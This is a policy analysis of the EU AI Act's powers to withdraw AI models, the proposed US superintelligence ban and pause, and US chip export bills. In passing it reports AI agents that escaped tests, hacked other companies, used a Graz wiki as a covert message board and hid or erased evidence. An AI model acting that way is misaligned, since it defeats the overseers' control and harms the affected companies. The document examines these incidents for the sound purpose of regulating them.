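Unlike the American bills and Sobel's amendment, the European Union's AI Act is already law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make the developer of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's supply in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. This power covers American and Chinese developers too, because it applies to models offered in Europe, wherever they were trained. By early December the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers, which is to demand information.

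The Act calls a company that places a model on the EU market a "provider". Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society. The Commission can therefore act before an accident happens, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for one under the Kill Switch Act.

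### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Anything beyond the documents the Act already requires must be necessary to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The provider's information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
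| 93 | Require compliance, risk reduction, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with one of the steps above |

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so the harshest measures have the fewest explicit conditions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence, but Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to try milder measures first. A court would probably still ask why a milder measure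 would not have worked.

Evaluations can be very intrusive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal how officials were testing the model. Before an evaluation, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these cases, must consult a board of member-state representatives.

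Before demanding any measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. Anthropic also made commitments to get its models back in June, but under the Act such commitments would become part of a formal decision.

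Although Article 93 uses the word "requesting", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for measures. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one. Article 101 does not cover review of a withdrawal itself. To challenge a withdrawal, a provider would have to use its general right under the EU treaties to ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision addressed to it. The decision would stay in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

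The maximum fine grows with the company, unlike the flat daily fines in the American bills. But 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A company that made a fifth of its sales in Europe would take in that much there in about eight weeks, so it might gain by defying a withdrawal order for longer. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could solve this problem, but sets no rate for them.

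### Four months of questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91 obliges a provider to answer these requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information".

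Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

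In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

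Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still collecting facts. That is slow, but it is not a fair test of how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency, because its powers took effect only after the attack and OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype. The Commission's limited ability to find things out for itself is more worrying. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies did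 not always know what their agents were doing.

### Could the Commission act within hours?

The Commission could probably act quickly under the law. Dialogue with the provider is optional, Article 93 sets no waiting period, and the Commission can use its powers before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural rules also let it order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. To order them, it needs only a prima facie finding, one based on first appearances, that the provider has infringed the Act.

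A provider could make two arguments against an order made this way. Danger alone is not enough for an interim measure, so a company that had followed every rule could argue that there was no infringement. The Commission also created this route in rules it adopted under provisions about evaluations and fines, and a court might decide that such rules cannot add a power to ban a model. The Commission could avoid both arguments by using Article 93 directly, but it would then have to show that a restriction was necessary and appropriate, perhaps with very little evidence.

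Getting that evidence quickly would be harder. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, but an American company might be unable to grant it without breaking American law. The Commission could respond by restricting the model in Europe, but this would punish the company for the American government's decision.

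The EU is trying to depend less on what companies tell it. Its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. These environments would help most if officials had tested a model before an emergency. The Commission would also need someone authorized to sign an order at night, because Article 93 gives the power to "the Commission" and names no official. Lutnick, by contrast, needed only a letter to restrict Anthropic's models within hours.

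### What access to the market can and cannot do

The Act covers any model that a company supplies commercially for distribution or use in the EU, even free of charge. A developer with no European data centre may still have millions of European customers, and the Commission can threaten that business. Sobel's amendment would give Britain no comparable leverage over a foreign developer. A developer could also carry out a European restriction more precisely than the American one in June, because the European restriction would depend on users' location, not their citizenship.

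A withdrawal in Europe would not oblige the provider to stop training the model, selling it to Americans or running it in data centres elsewhere. For an open model, it would end the provider's distribution in Europe but leave existing copies in use. A developer could also choose never to release a model in Europe, which would leave the Commission nothing to withdraw, but the model could still harm Europeans. OpenAI's agents could have used the Graz wiki even if the company had never had a European customer.

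The threat of losing the European market might still change what a company does abroad. If the Commission required OpenAI to reduce the risk of its agents escaping, the obvious remedy would be to improve its test environments in the United States. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to do that or give up its European sales. The Commission would also face pressure from the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

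### Models still in testing

The summer incidents began in tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during the test but does once the model gets out and affects the EU market.

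The official's reading would give companies a good reason to contain their tests, but it fits awkwardly with a law built around supplying products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support for a broad reading. A provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A company could still argue that merely testing a model does not put it into service.

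This dispute matters more for fines than for an emergency stop. Withdrawing an unreleased prototype from the European market would achieve nothing, because nobody there can buy it. The Commission could only fine the developer afterwards.

### One enforcer for 27 countries

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so 27 national parliaments did not each have to pass a law on frontier models. The Act gives the Commission exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules. The EU's data protection law is also a regulation, but 27 national authorities enforce it, and Christoph notes that critics have called some of them underfunded and inconsistent.

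The member states could agree to this because they already had the institutions it needs. They had long accepted laws made jointly by their governments and the European Parliament, and the Commission already enforced competition law against large foreign companies. The Court of Justice could settle disputes with rulings that bound everyone. The EU's single market was also so large that developers would be reluctant to leave it. Countries without a common executive and court could copy the Act's text, but each would have to enforce its own version or agree to recognise the others' orders.

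Relying on a single enforcer is also risky, because if the Commission hesitates for fear of a trade dispute, no national authority can use Article 93 in its place. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei has called for more technical experts, political backing and operational independence. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to use all of the Act's powers, including removing models from the market. They also ask for the means to verify what providers say about their own models.

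### The six questions

The Act's rule on who may order a stop is workable, provided the Commission decides in advance which official can sign the order. The scope of an order is also fairly clear, since the Commission can name a model and restrict all or part of its supply in the EU. The Commission can act on a danger that has not yet caused harm, though most of the evidence still comes from the provider.

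It is less certain how a restriction or withdrawal would be carried out. None of the four articles requires a provider to maintain a tested way of cutting off European users, and none gives the Commission power over the data centres where the model runs. A cooperative provider could probably block European users with its existing controls, but the Commission would have no quick alternative if the provider refused.

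A provider can ask a court to review a restriction, but it might lose weeks of European sales before the court ruled. The largest gap is that Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction or withdrawal and does not specify what a provider must show to bring its model back. The commitments procedure could supply those terms, but the Act describes it as a way to settle a case before the Commission demands a measure. If the Commission withdraws a model, it should state in the same decision which tests the model must pass to return and who will run them.

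## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the case for and against halting alone

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new government department had written rules for it. Officials enforcing the EU's AI Act or the AI Kill Switch Act would act against a particular model, but this bill would also stop companies whose models had shown no fault. It would not apply to companies in China or other countries, so its critics ask whether a country that halts alone would fall behind.

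### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence usually refers to a theoretical system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks, but a ban backed by prison sentences needs a more exact definition. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count under the bill if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes overthrowing the federal government as a form of disempowerment.

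The first test was originally easier to meet. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably meet that description. The later wording is less likely to cover existing products, but neither the summary nor the press release specifies which humans to compare a model with. A model could beat the average adult in most domains long before it beat the best specialist in each.

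The second test is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely check whether a system could destroy humanity. Officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The bill therefore bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. If the ban applies to any system capable of deception, it might cover models already on sale, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done.

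### A pause that waits for a department

The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Stan reports that it would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Existing chatbots would not automatically become illegal, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

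Like the 737 MAX grounding, the pause would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. But the condition depends on the government's progress, not on the safety of any model. Airlines could repair their aircraft, while an AI developer could only wait or lobby for the department's budget. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by declaring the department ready with very weak rules. Because government departments always have vacancies, the law should name an official who must certify that this one is ready.

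The pause would probably last more than a year. The Kill Switch Act would give an existing department 90 days to write a much smaller set of rules, but a new department would first need money, a secretary, and enough technical staff to judge a frontier model.

Another problem is that the pause would start before the department existed, even though the sponsors want it to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. Until the department was set up, the government would have to rely mainly on companies' fear of prosecution to halt all advanced development, unless another agency took over the monitoring.

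### Charters, approval and penalties

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter (a licence to operate). It would also have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions.

According to Tom's Guide, the bill would let the department order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Congress could adopt this shutdown authority alone, without the pause, the charters or the permanent ban.

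The penalties are much harsher than those in the Kill Switch Act. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a sentence the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forced dissolution and a permanent ban on doing business.

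A large developer might treat a fine of $20 million a day as a cost of doing business, but none could treat dissolution that way. However, the government might not dare to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, because that would hurt its customers too. Prosecutors might prefer a settlement, and the company would know that.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing the bill, cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI systems had hacked into other companies. The sponsors also complained that no developer had taken meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to halt when its technology became unsafe. That complaint was too sweeping, since OpenAI had suspended some of its work on Astra in August. But OpenAI itself still decided what to suspend and for how long,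 which is the sponsors' better argument for a law.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass. It was still in committee in early November. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports a guaranteed ability to shut models down, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that the Trump administration has begun calling AI in general "super intelligence". Voters may therefore mistake the bill for a ban on all AI.

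### The data-centre bill

Sanders had already tried to slow AI development by restricting its hardware. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. According to its official title, the bill would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The ban would also cover upgrades to existing AI data centres. A draft from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) defines an AI data centre to include its equipment and server racks as well as its buildings.

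This bill would not halt development, because companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres. An ordinary chip shortage might slow them about as much as the bill would. But the bill would be much simpler to enforce than the later one, because a large data centre is hard to build in secret and an inspector doesn't need to understand the models inside.

The two bills also treat other countries differently. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence, with the new department working alongside the State Department. It includes export controls among the policies the government should use. The moratorium bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from AI's dangers and protect workers. This would give foreign governments a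 reason to pass such laws even if they never signed an agreement.

The weakness of that approach is its standard, because the US government would have to decide which countries' laws were good enough, and that decision could easily become part of a trade dispute. The United States would also be demanding protections that it had not yet enacted, since the moratorium would end only when Congress passed them. A broad rule might cut off friendly countries with no frontier developers while doing little about chips that rivals had already bought.

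### Why a halt needs more monitoring

Inspectors checking compliance with a shutdown order know which company to visit, but to enforce a halt they have to confirm that nobody in the country is doing the prohibited work.

Inspectors would first need a list of every group of chips large enough for a covered training run. They would then have to learn what those chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a busy data centre looks much the same from outside. A company could also split a training run between several sites, or describe the later stages of training as maintenance of an old model. Inspectors would therefore need records of the total computing work behind each model, and a way to check that the records were genuine.

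A fixed threshold would also catch less over time. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, the group that worked on the British amendment, gives the example of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. It cites an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the model may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent costs about $73 today, a fall of more than 500-fold. The paper presents this as a gain in training efficiency, but cheaper hardware must account for part of it, so the number of operations has probably fallen by less than the price. Even so, the equivalent of a model that needs 10²⁵ operations now will need fewer in a few years. If the department lowered the threshold to keep up, it would have to watch many more companies and universities.

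Missing a violator would also matter more under a halt than under a shutdown order. A shutdown order still removes most of the danger if one small host keeps running the model. But a developer that secretly keeps training during a halt gains on every competitor that obeyed, and the others have more reason to cheat as soon as they suspect it.

### Would rivals catch up?

In September Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he is right about the stakes, a long American halt would give that lead away. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged objections to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

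Much of the support the sponsors cite for a halt is also conditional. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. The moratorium bill quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. That letter said the pause should include "all key actors", though it added that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on a pause quickly.

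The best reply to the objection is that rivals are partly copying American models, so they should slow down when new ones stop appearing. Leahy and Alfour provide some support for this, although they oppose a unilateral halt on AI hardware. They claim that Chinese developers have used public access to American systems to distil versions that are nearly as strong, and that American companies publish important techniques and lose experienced staff to foreign competitors.

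However, they don't measure how much of China's progress depends on this, and Chinese companies also do original research. A pause on development would also leave existing American models on sale, so rivals could keep copying them until they caught up. To slow rivals before then, the government would have to restrict foreign access to those models as well, and Anthropic's experience in June showed how badly that can go.

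### Three months and twelve months

Recent estimates put Chinese and open models a few months behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a gap of about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

The table shows where the United States would stand on the day a halt ended, if every American developer had obeyed it and made no progress until then. One "month of progress" is the improvement the leading developers made in an average month before the halt. In the table, rivals either keep up that pace throughout the halt or slow to half of it once they have nothing left to copy.

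| Rivals' position and pace | After a three-month halt | After a twelve-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Four months behind, same pace | US ahead by 1 month | US behind by 8 months |
| Seven months behind, same pace | US ahead by 4 months | US behind by 5 months |
| Four months behind, half pace after catching up | US ahead by 1 month | US behind by 4 months |
| Seven months behind, half pace after catching up | US ahead by 4 months | US behind by 2.5 months |

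In the third row, for example, the rivals catch up after four months and then spend eight months at half pace, which puts them four months of progress ahead of the Americans. The United States would still lead after a year-long halt only if rivals that started four months behind averaged less than a third of their old pace throughout.

Someone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it would care less about the American lead than about when the first dangerous system appears anywhere. Suppose an American company would otherwise have built that system first. If rivals keep their pace, a three-month American halt delays it by three months, but a twelve-month halt delays it by only four to seven, because a rival then builds it first. Halting beyond that point weakens the United States' position without delaying the system any further.

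That result changes if rivals do depend on copying. Suppose the dangerous system is a year away when the halt begins, and rivals slow to half speed once they catch up. The rivals would need 28 to 31 months to build it. The American companies would resume after 12 months and build it in month 24. The halt would delay the system by a full year, and the American companies would still be first. The case for a long unilateral halt therefore depends heavily on how much rivals slow down without a leader, and the estimates of the present gap don't measure that.

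A lag estimate measures how long followers have taken to match a leader that kept advancing, not how fast they could advance with nobody to follow. It also cannot fully account for models that companies keep for internal use, so the real American lead may be longer than four months. A result for hacking may not hold for biology or scientific research. A match on a set of tests is also weak evidence of which country has the chips to train the next model, or could run enough copies of it to make a military or economic difference.

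Some open models are American rather than Chinese, and an American halt would bind their developers too, so a small gap between open and closed models does not by itself show that foreign rivals are close. If a foreign developer took the lead and published its model's weights, American companies could download them and recover some lost ground, provided the law allowed it.

Based on these figures, the United States could spend three months testing its newest models and probably still have the best ones afterwards, on almost any assumption. But the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last as long as it took to build a department, which puts it much closer to the right-hand column.

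### ControlAI's alternative

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but it opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, use the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad. Even if American companies could do none of these things, Chinese companies could continue.

They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and today's AI systems. They think a country gains by banning superintelligence even if no others do, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. Precursors have many other uses, including in warfare, biology and software, so a country that gives them up alone weakens itself. By that reasoning, they should welcome the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill but object to its pause,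 which would also stop work on ordinary frontier models.

The distinction makes sense but is hard to base a law on. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, officials have to stop a company while it still has only a precursor, and give up whatever else that precursor could have done. The closer a company gets to superintelligence, the more valuable its latest model is likely to be, and the more a country would give up by imposing a ban alone.

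For precursors, Leahy and Alfour propose international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Members would monitor one another and punish violations with measures such as sanctions and export controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also drafted an international agreement. Waiting for others protects a country from halting alone, but development continues everywhere until enough countries have joined.

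Congress could borrow the idea for a domestic law. The law could permit a short halt immediately, no longer than the lead that American companies probably have, and allow a longer one only if named countries adopted matching restrictions that American officials could check. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would accept something close to the longer, conditional halt. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the United States would instead pause development first and negotiate afterwards. That might persuade other governments that the United States was serious, but they would also know that the pause did not depend on anything they did.

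## Chip controls as a way to reach AI development abroad

A country that halts AI development at home cannot order foreign developers to stop, but it may be able to limit the chips they can buy. The United States is unusually well placed to do this because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and supply much of the equipment that makes them. The Commerce Department had used export law for years to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment before it stretched the same law to cover two AI models in June 2026. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would widen the chip and equipment restrictions.

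### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, a Californian company, is the leading designer of AI chips. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan, and uses machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines of this kind.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home countries | Effect of refusing to supply a country |
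|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Its developers cannot buy the best finished chips |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | Its own chip designers must find another factory |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Its AI chips lack the memory they need |
| Printing machines | ASML | Netherlands | Its factories fall behind the best chips made elsewhere |
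| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Its factories struggle to expand |

American law also applies to some foreign companies. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the Commerce Department claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC therefore has to follow American rules on some sales from Taiwan to China. Commerce cannot send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory uninvited, but a company that defied the rule could lose its American equipment and customers.

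Few other governments could do the same. The Netherlands could block ASML's exports and Taiwan could block TSMC's, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Whether Congress has passed the bills

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The Chip Security Act would help officials find smuggled chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Congressional leaders agreed to attach all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

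The Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three measures (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). The House passed its version on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but without comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

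The bills have a good chance of passing, since Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues President Trump will have to sign the package because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. Nvidia has since lost much of its influence in Congress, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's government calls the espionage allegations unfounded.

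### The Chip Security Act

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have had to report credible signs that a chip had been moved, transferred or tampered with. The department would also have studied ways to check what a chip was computing and to alter how illegally acquired chips work. Those two studies could have led towards a way to shut chips down remotely.

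Both had disappeared from the list of required studies by June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. This could be a location check, a periodic site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms later, but the deadlines would give it about four years to do so.

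The amendment also says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not help inspectors enforce an American halt. Eastland similarly describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or some way of monitoring the inventory for exported chips.

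### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The House version of this bill sets two levels of chip performance, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sellers would need a licence for each sale of chips above the lower level to a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They could not sell chips above the higher level to those countries at all. Lawfare places Nvidia's H200 chip in the licensed tier. The ban would cover chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200.

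Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in a November draft, while Eastland, writing later, gives a minimum of 18 months. The bill also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

Under the House version, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. A joint resolution normally needs the President's signature, so if he favoured the sale, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* therefore overstates this power by treating it as a veto.

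*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists what Commerce would have to certify before approving a licence. The sale must not reduce the American chip supply, break existing limits on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorised people use them remotely. None of these conditions concerns whether the buyer's AI is safe, so a Chinese developer could not regain access to chips by improving its safeguards, nor could China's government do so by halting frontier development. If Congress wanted to use chip sales to bring China into a joint halt, it would have to add a condition that China could meet.

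### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act does contain such a condition, but for allies. If the United States alone stopped selling chip-making equipment to China, Dutch and Japanese companies could take over the business. U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would try to prevent this in steps:

1. Within 60 days, Commerce and the State Department list the equipment to control and the Chinese factories to cut off.
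2. American diplomats ask allies that make such equipment to adopt matching controls.
3. After 150 days, officials certify which allies have done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. Commerce applies American controls directly to equipment from any ally that has not.
5. Commerce may lift those controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

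A House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives allies more time to act. They would have 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days, and the measure expires after five years. If an ally failed to act, Commerce would send that country's equipment makers "is informed" letters, the kind of notice that Lutnick sent Anthropic. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the Senate sponsor, says the bill covers every facility of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

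This is a useful model for extending a shutdown authority to other countries, because an ally knows what it must do, by when, and how to get the American controls lifted. It is also coercive. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and an ally that gives up such sales under threat may be less willing to cooperate on other matters. The Senate text itself calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path".

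The final version is weaker on servicing. Earlier drafts would have blocked companies such as ASML from servicing restricted chip-making machines in China, but according to Eastland, the version that negotiators approved lets them do so with American permission. This matters because the machines need regular maintenance, and refusing to service them gradually reduces what existing factories can produce.

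### How to check where a chip is

A location check can use the time a chip takes to reply. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away.

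Indirect cables and busy networks add delay, which can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still inside it. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in another country or just that the network is congested.

The accuracy depends on where the servers are. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a chip in China would take at least about 20 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. If the chip replies within five milliseconds, it is not in China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a two-millisecond reply to a server there could come from either Vietnam or China. Officials would need several servers, or an inspection, to be sure.

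Smugglers could attack the key instead of the timing. If they extracted it from a chip, they could put it in another device in Singapore that would answer while the chip worked in Shenzhen. They could also disconnect the chip. Officials would notice that it had stopped replying but would not know where it had gone. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

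Audits have weaknesses too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would let a dishonest operator prepare for each visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but one prosecution makes the worry look reasonable. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who counted servers might have missed this, but a dummy server could not have signed a reply with a real chip's key.

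An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it was feasible, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track its chips' locations for American government audits. The technology is therefore ready to use, but Nvidia's decision to deploy it is little evidence of how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

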